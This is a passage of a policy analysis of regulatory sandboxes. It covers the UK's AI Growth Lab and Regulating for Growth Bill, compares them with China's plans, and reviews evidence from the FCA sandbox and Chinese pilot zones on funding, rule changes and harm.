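| Statement | Consumers | Workers | Fundamental rights | Safety | Intellectual property |
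|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for evidence, main text | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Call for evidence, question to respondents | Named | Named | Named | Not named | Named |
| Minister in the House of Lords, March 2026 | Not named | Not named | Named | Named | Not named |
| King's Speech notes on trials, May 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Not named | Not named |

Some of these were examples, not complete lists, so a missing word doesn't prove that the policy changed. But ministers have avoided a firm commitment on safety. In a Lords exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the red lines. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that there would be "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety". Safeguards could still allow a safety rule to be relaxed under certain conditions, which a red line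 would prevent.

The radiology example may explain the caution. Medical radiation regulations exist to protect patients, so a red line around every safety provision would rule out the department's own strongest example for the Lab. A workable red line would probably protect the level of safety while letting the method change. For instance, the law might bar trials from exposing patients to more risk than ordinary care, but let ministers change who reads the scan.

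Somebody would then have to judge the risk before the trial started. Much of the evidence could come from a test that needs no change in the law, in which the software and a radiologist read every scan separately and only the radiologist's report affects the patient's care. If the software did at least as well over 100,000 scans, a trial without the signature would be much easier to defend.

DSIT also promised to leave consumers' rights to redress unchanged, whether they come from consumer law, contract or tort (the law on civil wrongs such as negligence). A patient with a missed tumour would therefore keep the right to sue for negligence, but might struggle to say who was negligent. Such a patient would usually argue that a professional was careless, and in this trial no professional would have read the scan. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, wants more clarity about liability and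 thinks companies would invest more if they had it. The simplest solution would be a licence condition that makes one party pay first, as the operating company does in China's automated-vehicle trials.

### From proposal to bill

The proposal is now part of a broader plan, the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in May 2026. The bill would create sandbox powers for the whole economy, including medicines, autonomous ships and defence technology as well as AI. The government did not announce an AI bill, an absence that Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) calls conspicuous. The UK would therefore have a power to relax rules for AI before it had a general AI law. China could end up in the same position if its sandboxes open before it passes such a law.

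On 8 June the government launched an "advisory" AI Growth Lab, starting with legal services. The official guidance, *Advisory AI Growth Lab*, says the lab helps innovators navigate existing regulatory frameworks. The regulators taking part include the ICO and those for solicitors (the SRA) and licensed conveyancers, who handle property sales (ICO, 2026). The SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* (2026) gave 27 September as the closing date for applications and confirmed that participants would stay within existing requirements.

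The first scheme to carry the Growth Lab's name therefore can't do what the Growth Lab was meant to do, but it may still be useful. A company selling AI for house purchases can now put a question to three regulators at once, when it might otherwise get different answers from each. In the government's announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, Rafie Faruq of the legal software company Genie AI said that clear, joined-up support gives companies the confidence to build quickly.

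*Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the government's July guidance for businesses, describes how the stronger version would work. The government identifies a legal barrier, legislates for a sandbox, and then invites companies to apply. Companies agree the scope and safeguards, run the test under monitoring and hand over evidence. The government then decides whether to seek a permanent change. A company with an unusual problem would have to persuade officials that the problem justifies its own legislation before it could apply.

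In September the chancellor, John Healey, committed to having the powers ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). No minister could therefore use the Growth Lab to switch off a rule in 2026. The government is already considering further uses. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes preparatory work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks in critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry. This sandbox would need strong technical isolation as well as a legal agreement, because an agent with access to a power company's network could do serious damage by mistake.

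### The arguments for and against

Supporters think that existing regulators are too slow for new products. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomes the Lab in *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* as a step towards regulation that favours growth while helping companies deploy AI safely. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, go further and propose a statutory UK Innovation Office to oversee trials under modified rules in all sectors and carry through the reforms that follow. They report that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on regulation as medium-sized ones. Small firms would benefit most from simpler rules, but they would also find the licence, the monitoring and the final report hardest to manage.

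Some respondents wanted sandboxes to do more than remove rules. *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025), from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), describes the institute's own sandbox project, which tests possible regulation for workplace AI before it becomes law. This is a good idea that the government's plan mostly lacks. The planned sandboxes start from a rule that blocks a product, so they are unlikely to examine harms that no rule yet covers. BILETA (2026), an association of law and technology academics, supported turning sandbox evidence into legislation quickly, but also asked for legal protection for researchers who probe high-risk models for weaknesses.

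DSIT's questionnaire was not well suited to finding opponents. DSIT asked how far the Lab would make it easier to develop or adopt AI, and offered the answers "much easier", "somewhat easier", no effect and "don't know". Respondents who expected the Lab to make things harder had to say so elsewhere. DSIT promised to publish a summary of the responses, but in May an MP was still asking in a written question whether it planned to respond (UK Parliament, 2026).

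The power to change the law is more controversial than the trials. Lawyers call a power for ministers to amend Acts through secondary legislation a "Henry VIII power", after the king who ruled partly by proclamation. Members of Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it. They would have to approve the sandbox power before knowing which laws ministers would later suspend, so the wording of the red lines is very important. In the same September announcement, HM Treasury reported that ministers had been told public consultations are not always necessary. If ministers apply that advice to sandboxes, patients or workers might learn about a relaxed rule only after the trial has begun.

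The government responds that the bill is "not about deregulation" (*The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes*) and that strict safeguards will apply to every trial. The bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider growth and let ministers tell them what growth means in their field. Regulators would keep their main duties, such as safety, but a regulator under pressure to show growth could find it hard to recommend ending a popular trial.

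In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) sees a reasonably good chance that the bill will help regulation adapt faster if the government can make successful changes permanent quickly, but expects the bill to make the system more complex. This seems right, at least at first, because licensed companies would follow one version of the law during a trial and their competitors another. A hospital buying from both would have to know which version applied to each supplier.

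The evidence for legal powers is also weaker than DSIT suggests. The department argues that sandboxes which modify statutes can bring exceptional returns, and cites faster launches by firms that the FCA helped. But the FCA was running its own scheme and can relax only its own rules, so those launches don't show that ministers need a power over other regulators' schemes.

In the Lords, Lord Holmes supported the Lab but asked for a single AI bill instead of piecemeal legislation. Lord Hunt asked whether the government would legislate on superintelligent AI and the loss of control over defence systems. Baroness Lloyd treated that as a separate matter and pointed to the AI Security Institute's testing, according to Parallel Parliament. Keeping the two matters separate makes sense for a delivery robot, but it will be harder to do if the network-defence sandbox goes ahead.

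### Who may switch a rule off?

When the FCA waives a rule, the people deciding usually know why the rule exists, because their own organisation wrote it. The FCA also has to deal with the complaints if a waiver harms customers. However, a regulator can be too attached to its own rules, and it can't waive anyone else's.

The Growth Lab and the NDRC's plan both try to overcome that limit, and both come from parts of government that promote industry. The UK's briefing notes name China among the countries moving faster on market trials. The two plans differ most in legal power. British ministers are asking Parliament for authority to modify other bodies' rules, whereas the NDRC has announced no such request and would currently need the agreement of the authority responsible for each rule.

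The UK has also published much more about its terms, including which kinds of law ministers intend to protect and how a successful trial could change the law for everyone. Wang named no protected rights and offered periodic reviews of the rules without linking them to the sandboxes. The approaches could diverge widely on copyright, since DSIT made intellectual property a red line, while Hangzhou's draft would widen the fair use of copyrighted training data.

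The department's model with a lead regulator would suit China better than its other model. The NDRC could choose the field and bring the authorities together, and the health or financial regulator could run the trial under its existing powers. The NDRC, an economic planning body, would then not have to decide whether software may read an X-ray without a doctor.

A regulator could still refuse every request. The UK's plan would deal with this by letting ministers change the rule, but they could also use that power to overrule a regulator that had good reasons to refuse. A fairer arrangement would require the regulator to publish its reasons, and ministers to answer them in Parliament before suspending the rule. In China, the NDRC could take a dispute with another ministry to the State Council, which oversees both.

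## What studies show about whether sandboxes work

A sandbox takes up a lot of officials' time, so it matters whether it helps the firms that take part, leads to better rules, or prevents harm to the public. Economists have mostly studied the benefits to firms, and mostly in finance. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. Yet *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a "dearth of empirical research" on what sandboxes achieve.

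### Do firms raise more money?

The FCA's sandbox in the UK has the best data. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, looked at the 118 firms that the FCA accepted in five batches between November 2016 and April 2019. They used PitchBook, a commercial database, for records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019. They removed large companies and firms with incomplete records, which left 56 firms.

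Because the FCA picks promising start-ups for its sandbox, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter in a later batch, rather than with ordinary start-ups. Both groups eventually passed the same selection, so the main difference between them was timing. Firms that had entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average chance of 6.1%.

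As a check, the researchers compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's gender. The gain was again about 15%. The exact percentage is uncertain because most firms raise no money in most quarters, and the result can depend on how the calculation treats those zeros. But other statistical methods also showed a gain.

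Investors seem to have treated admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality. The effect on investment was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and had faded after about two years, whereas it should have built up slowly if investors had gradually learned that the products were good. Young and small firms gained most, and the new money came disproportionately from first-time investors, including Americans, who would have found it hard to judge a small British start-up from a distance.

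Advice also seems to have mattered. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, presumably because those executives needed less help from an FCA case officer to understand the rules.

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same sandbox and found less benefit. They matched each sandbox firm with one high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, which gave them 38 pairs for fundraising and 46 for company accounts. Sandbox firms were bigger, with an average of about 22 employees against 11, and raised money in 17% of quarters against 13% for the others. But they did no better after entering the sandbox. They raised money in about 20% of quarters before entry and about 16% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mostly picked better companies and did little to speed them up.

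The two studies conflict less than they appear to. After adjusting for industry and date, Hellmann and colleagues estimate a fall of 1.4 percentage points in a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter. Because their sample is small, the margin of error is about seven points either way, and the three-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. Hellmann and colleagues also follow firms for up to three years after entry, so their average would understate a benefit that fades after two. They note that the two studies also differ in how they adjust for traits such as a firm's age and whether it is based in London.

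I think admission to a sandbox probably helped young firms raise money for a while, but how much it helped is uncertain. Extra capital for one firm also isn't necessarily a gain for the country, since the investors might otherwise have backed a different start-up.

Hellmann and colleagues did find that more start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after one of its firms entered the sandbox, and that more firms outside the sandbox raised money after a year. Perhaps competitors learned that the FCA would accept a certain kind of product. However, firms may also apply to the sandbox just as their industry is about to grow quickly, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

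Another measure is whether firms survive. Chatenay (2021), in *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed*, reported the news site AltFi's finding that 22% of participants had gone out of business. Start-ups often fail, and the count has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the sandbox helped. In the published version of their study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found that entering the sandbox improved firms' chances of survival and increased patenting. Both results can be true if even more of these firms would have failed without the sandbox.

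### What the Chinese zones can tell us

Researchers have also published many estimates of what China's AI pilot zones achieved. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in pilot cities with the change in other cities over the same years. If start-up numbers grow by 12% in pilot cities and by 9% elsewhere, researchers attribute the extra three percentage points to the zones. That estimate is right only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the zones.

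That is hard to believe here, because the science ministry favoured cities that already had a large AI industry. Those cities were bound to gain more from the worldwide AI boom after 2022 than a city with no AI companies, with or without a title from the ministry.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* acknowledges part of this problem. Because pilot cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen are in rich provinces, the study repeats its test using only provinces that contain a pilot city. It still finds more youth entrepreneurship in the pilot cities. But the estimate rises from 0.142 to 0.465 when the study adds control variables, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which controls are included. The restricted test also still compares Shenzhen with much poorer cities in Guangdong.

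Other studies find small or uneven effects. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* finds that, after allowing for an overlapping low-carbon city scheme, the AI zones raised firms' efficiency in green research by 0.018 and in green innovation output by 0.014, on the study's own scales. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* examines the industry ministry's application zones and finds a significant effect on innovation only in cities of the Yangtze River Economic Belt, which it attributes to the region's capital, technology and talent. Zones may therefore help mainly cities that already have these resources.

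Local subsidies could explain much of any effect. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, assembled a database of 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. They found that local governments spend almost 5% more on the relevant policy area while an experiment is running. The AI zones' rules directed local governments to invest more. To isolate the zones' effect, a researcher would have to compare pilot cities with others that spent as much on AI. Even a perfect estimate would be weak evidence about sandboxes, since the zones waived no legal duties.

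The word "fintech" causes similar confusion. Yu and Cho (2025), in *Fintech Pilot Programs and Digital Innovation*, studied schemes that began in 2011 and expanded in 2016, well before the central bank opened its trials. Using annual reports from listed companies, they found that companies in pilot areas used about 0.8 more words about digital innovation per thousand words of text. Research spending also rose by 0.24% of sales. But the schemes included interest subsidies, loan guarantees and public venture funds, so the effect can't be credited to supervision. Word counts are also a risky measure when companies know that officials are funding digital innovation.

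Yu and Cho treat the choice of pilot areas as unrelated to how local companies were doing, which is a big assumption given how ministries usually choose.

### Do trials lead to better rules?

Trials sometimes change rules. The clearest Chinese case is the 2015 drug-approval trial, which became national law. Spain's AI pilot led to new guidance. Hellmann and colleagues describe a smaller change in British crowdfunding. The first regulated platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. Hellmann and colleagues do not say that the first platform was in the sandbox, but the case shows how an agreement with one company can become the norm.

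It is harder to tell whether the new rules are better, because a regulator could change a rule after every trial and still draw the wrong conclusions. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) notes that the OECD wants sandboxes to provide evidence for possible reforms as well as a place to test products.

Wang and Yang's research on Chinese policy experiments is the best evidence on whether sandboxes work, and it gives the NDRC reason for concern. In more than 80% of the experiments, the test sites were richer than the places the authorities passed over, although the NDRC's own guidance calls for representative sites. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the imbalance to incentives inside government. For example, ambitious local politicians are keener to take part, and ministers' patronage ties affect which places they choose.

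The extra local spending then makes a policy look better than it is, and that spending disappears when the policy goes national. Wang and Yang tested whether the central government allows for all this when it reads the results. They looked at sites that received unexpected revenue from land sales during an experiment. These windfalls made national adoption significantly more likely, even though they didn't make the policy any better. Once a policy spread across the country, places that resembled the test sites benefited more than others. In the version published in 2025, Wang and Yang describe the central government as "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting such results.

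The same thing could easily happen with the X-ray software. Three leading hospitals in Shanghai test it, each with a new scanner and a senior radiologist who has time to check every report. The local government pays for an extra technician because it wants the trial to succeed. The results are excellent, and the health authorities approve the software nationwide. But in a county hospital with an old scanner and one tired radiologist, it misses far more tumours than expected from the trial.

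The obvious precaution is to include the county hospital in the trial and record what the local government spent. Officials would also need to hear about failures. According to Wang and Yang, an unsuccessful experiment in China usually stops expanding, and the authorities rarely cancel it openly. The next city may then repeat it without knowing that it failed elsewhere.

### Do they prevent harm?

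Neither of the UK studies counted customers' losses, complaints or refunds. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to assess the effect on consumers or financial stability, and that both are difficult to measure. AltFi's count covers failed companies, which doesn't measure harm to customers, because a firm can go bankrupt without hurting any customers and a profitable firm can hurt thousands.

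Tian, Li and Li (2024) measured one kind of safety, regional financial risk, in the Chinese study *试验性监管能抑制区域金融风险吗* ("Can Experimental Regulatory Oversight Mitigate Regional Financial Risks?"). Using data on small and medium-sized banks from 2015 to 2022, they report that the central bank's fintech trials significantly reduced this risk, especially among small, risky rural commercial banks. They think the trials worked by making banks more open and efficient and by attracting skilled staff.

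This result is encouraging, and it comes from a real regulatory sandbox. But the trials spread in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when much else was changing for small banks. The places that got them first, such as Beijing and Shanghai, were also not typical. And making a bank safer doesn't necessarily make it fairer. For example, the hypothetical loan agent could reduce the bank's losses by recommending against every delivery driver who applies.

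A related scheme had a worse result. In *金融科技会诱发企业超额银行借款吗？* ("Does Fintech Induce Excess Bank Borrowing?"), Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2024) used the central bank's pilot for *applying* financial technology, which is separate from its supervised trials, to study listed companies from 2016 to 2021. They found that the technology increased competition between banks, which then lent too much to win customers. Weaker companies ended up with too much debt and a higher risk of default.

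The harm came from many banks using the lending software at once, so no single bank's trial would have revealed it. Each bank could have tested its software, found that it worked as intended, and left the sandbox with a clean record. A regulator who wants to catch this sort of problem has to watch the whole market as well as the sandbox participants.

Serious harm is also rare, which makes small trials a poor way to measure it. Suppose a robot gives 300 shows without an accident. The usual rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials, so the true accident rate could still be as high as one in 100. Or suppose radiologists make a serious mistake in one scan out of 1,000. Without the X-ray software, they would make about ten such mistakes in a trial of 10,000 scans. If they made 15 with it, nobody could be sure that the software was to blame.

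A small trial is much better at finding common or obvious faults than rare ones that take time to notice. It can also prevent harm by keeping a bad product away from most of the public for six months, but a regulator could get the same benefit by limiting the number of users without the rest of the sandbox.

### The objections, and how well they hold up

Critics say that sandboxes get credit for firms that would have succeeded anyway. Hellmann and colleagues' results support this, and most of the Chinese zone studies can't rule it out. Cornelli and colleagues' comparison with later batches addresses this criticism well for the UK, although it is based on 56 firms. A regulator could settle the matter by choosing firms by lottery. If 60 suitable companies applied for 20 places, it could draw 20 names and follow all 60. Companies might resent losing a draw, but panels already reject companies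 and may not tell them why. A lottery would be a bad idea only where some applicants were clearly safer than others.

Investors' reaction to admission lends some support to the complaint that it acts as a seal of approval. Part of that reaction is reasonable, because the FCA screens applicants. But it screens them before the test, so someone who invests the week after admission does not yet know how well the product works. A patient who sees "approved for the government sandbox" in a hospital's advertisement is likely to be more seriously misled. The certificate should list the version admitted, the permitted use and the end date, and the trial agreement could ban companies from using admission in advertising.

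The worry that regulators grow too close to the firms they advise is harder to test, and none of these studies measured it. *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers* praises sandboxes for letting firms test new technology "under the benign watch of a financial regulator". A critic would say the benign watch is the problem, because a case officer who has spent six months helping a company design its test will naturally want it to pass.

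Officials can hardly learn about a new technology without talking to the people who build it, so keeping them apart is not a solution. It would be better for one official to advise the company and another, who has never worked with it, to decide on its exit from the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues cite Hester Peirce, a US securities commissioner, who feared the opposite danger, that regulators running a sandbox could become gatekeepers and slow innovation.

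Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, worry about competitors left outside the sandbox. If one lender can test a product under lighter rules, a rival with a similar product still bears the full cost of compliance and may lose customers for reasons unrelated to quality. The UK's spillover results count against the strongest version of this complaint, since more outsiders entered the industry and raised money after a firm joined the sandbox. But an industry average can hide a direct competitor that failed. The young firms that benefit may also be quite different from the established ones that lose business.

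Cornelli and colleagues recommend that regulators publish what they learn, which would partly offset the advantage that sandbox participants have over competitors. Competitors would benefit from the regulator's advice but still wouldn't get the waiver. To fix that, the regulator would have to offer the same terms to any company with a similar product and the same safeguards, and end all the waivers on the same date.

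Finally, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* repeats a World Bank finding that sandboxes use a lot of resources on a few selected firms, while innovation hubs, where any firm can ask a regulator questions, may help far more small companies sooner. The FCA funds its sandbox with levies on the firms it regulates, so a participant's competitors help pay for its advice. None of the studies here calculates a cost per participant, so it is unclear whether the UK's extra investment was worth the cost.

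Of the objections, I find this one the most convincing when a company only needs an answer about existing rules. A hub can give that answer in a meeting. A sandbox costs more, so it has to produce evidence that a meeting couldn't, and then share it. Spain's pilot is easier to justify by its public guides than by its service to twelve companies.

### From finance to AI

Some of the UK's results should carry over to AI. Investors in an AI start-up in a regulated field, like those in a young financial firm, can't tell whether the regulator will ever allow its product. The X-ray company would probably find it easier to raise money after admission. A Guangzhou programmer whose app needs no permit would gain less, because investors don't have to worry about approval.

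Large companies probably don't need a sandbox's help to raise capital. Cornelli and colleagues found no increase in capital for sandbox firms affiliated with big listed companies. Several of China's leading AI developers are big listed companies themselves. They might still want a waiver or an early say in new standards, but the sandbox is unlikely to do much for their funding.

The seal of approval carries over least well from financial sandboxes to AI. Financial products change too, and some already use AI, but the terms of a loan usually stay the same for a while. A year after its trial, the X-ray software would have had a dozen monthly updates that the regulator hadn't seen. In the UK, investors' enthusiasm faded after about two years. An AI certificate could be technically out of date within a few months, and hospitals might keep trusting it for much longer. The certificate would need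 to expire after a significant update unless the company repeated the important tests.

AI also spreads faster than most of the products in the UK study. A new lender has to find capital and check each borrower's identity, which slows it down even if the regulator does nothing, but a software company can update its product in every hospital in the country overnight. Hospitals that buy from different companies may also make the same mistakes at the same time if those companies all rely on one underlying model, much as the Chinese banks all lent too much at once. Regulators would need continuing reports from ordinary users after a product leaves the sandbox, and the power to limit how quickly it grows.

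The NDRC could make its scheme much easier to evaluate at very little cost. It could ask each sandbox to admit companies in batches, keep records on those it rejects, and measure the same errors and complaints among admitted and rejected companies for a year or two after the trial. Researchers could then repeat the UK comparison and include harm. The measurements have to start before the first company enters, because researchers can't later count the tumours that hospitals missed without the software.
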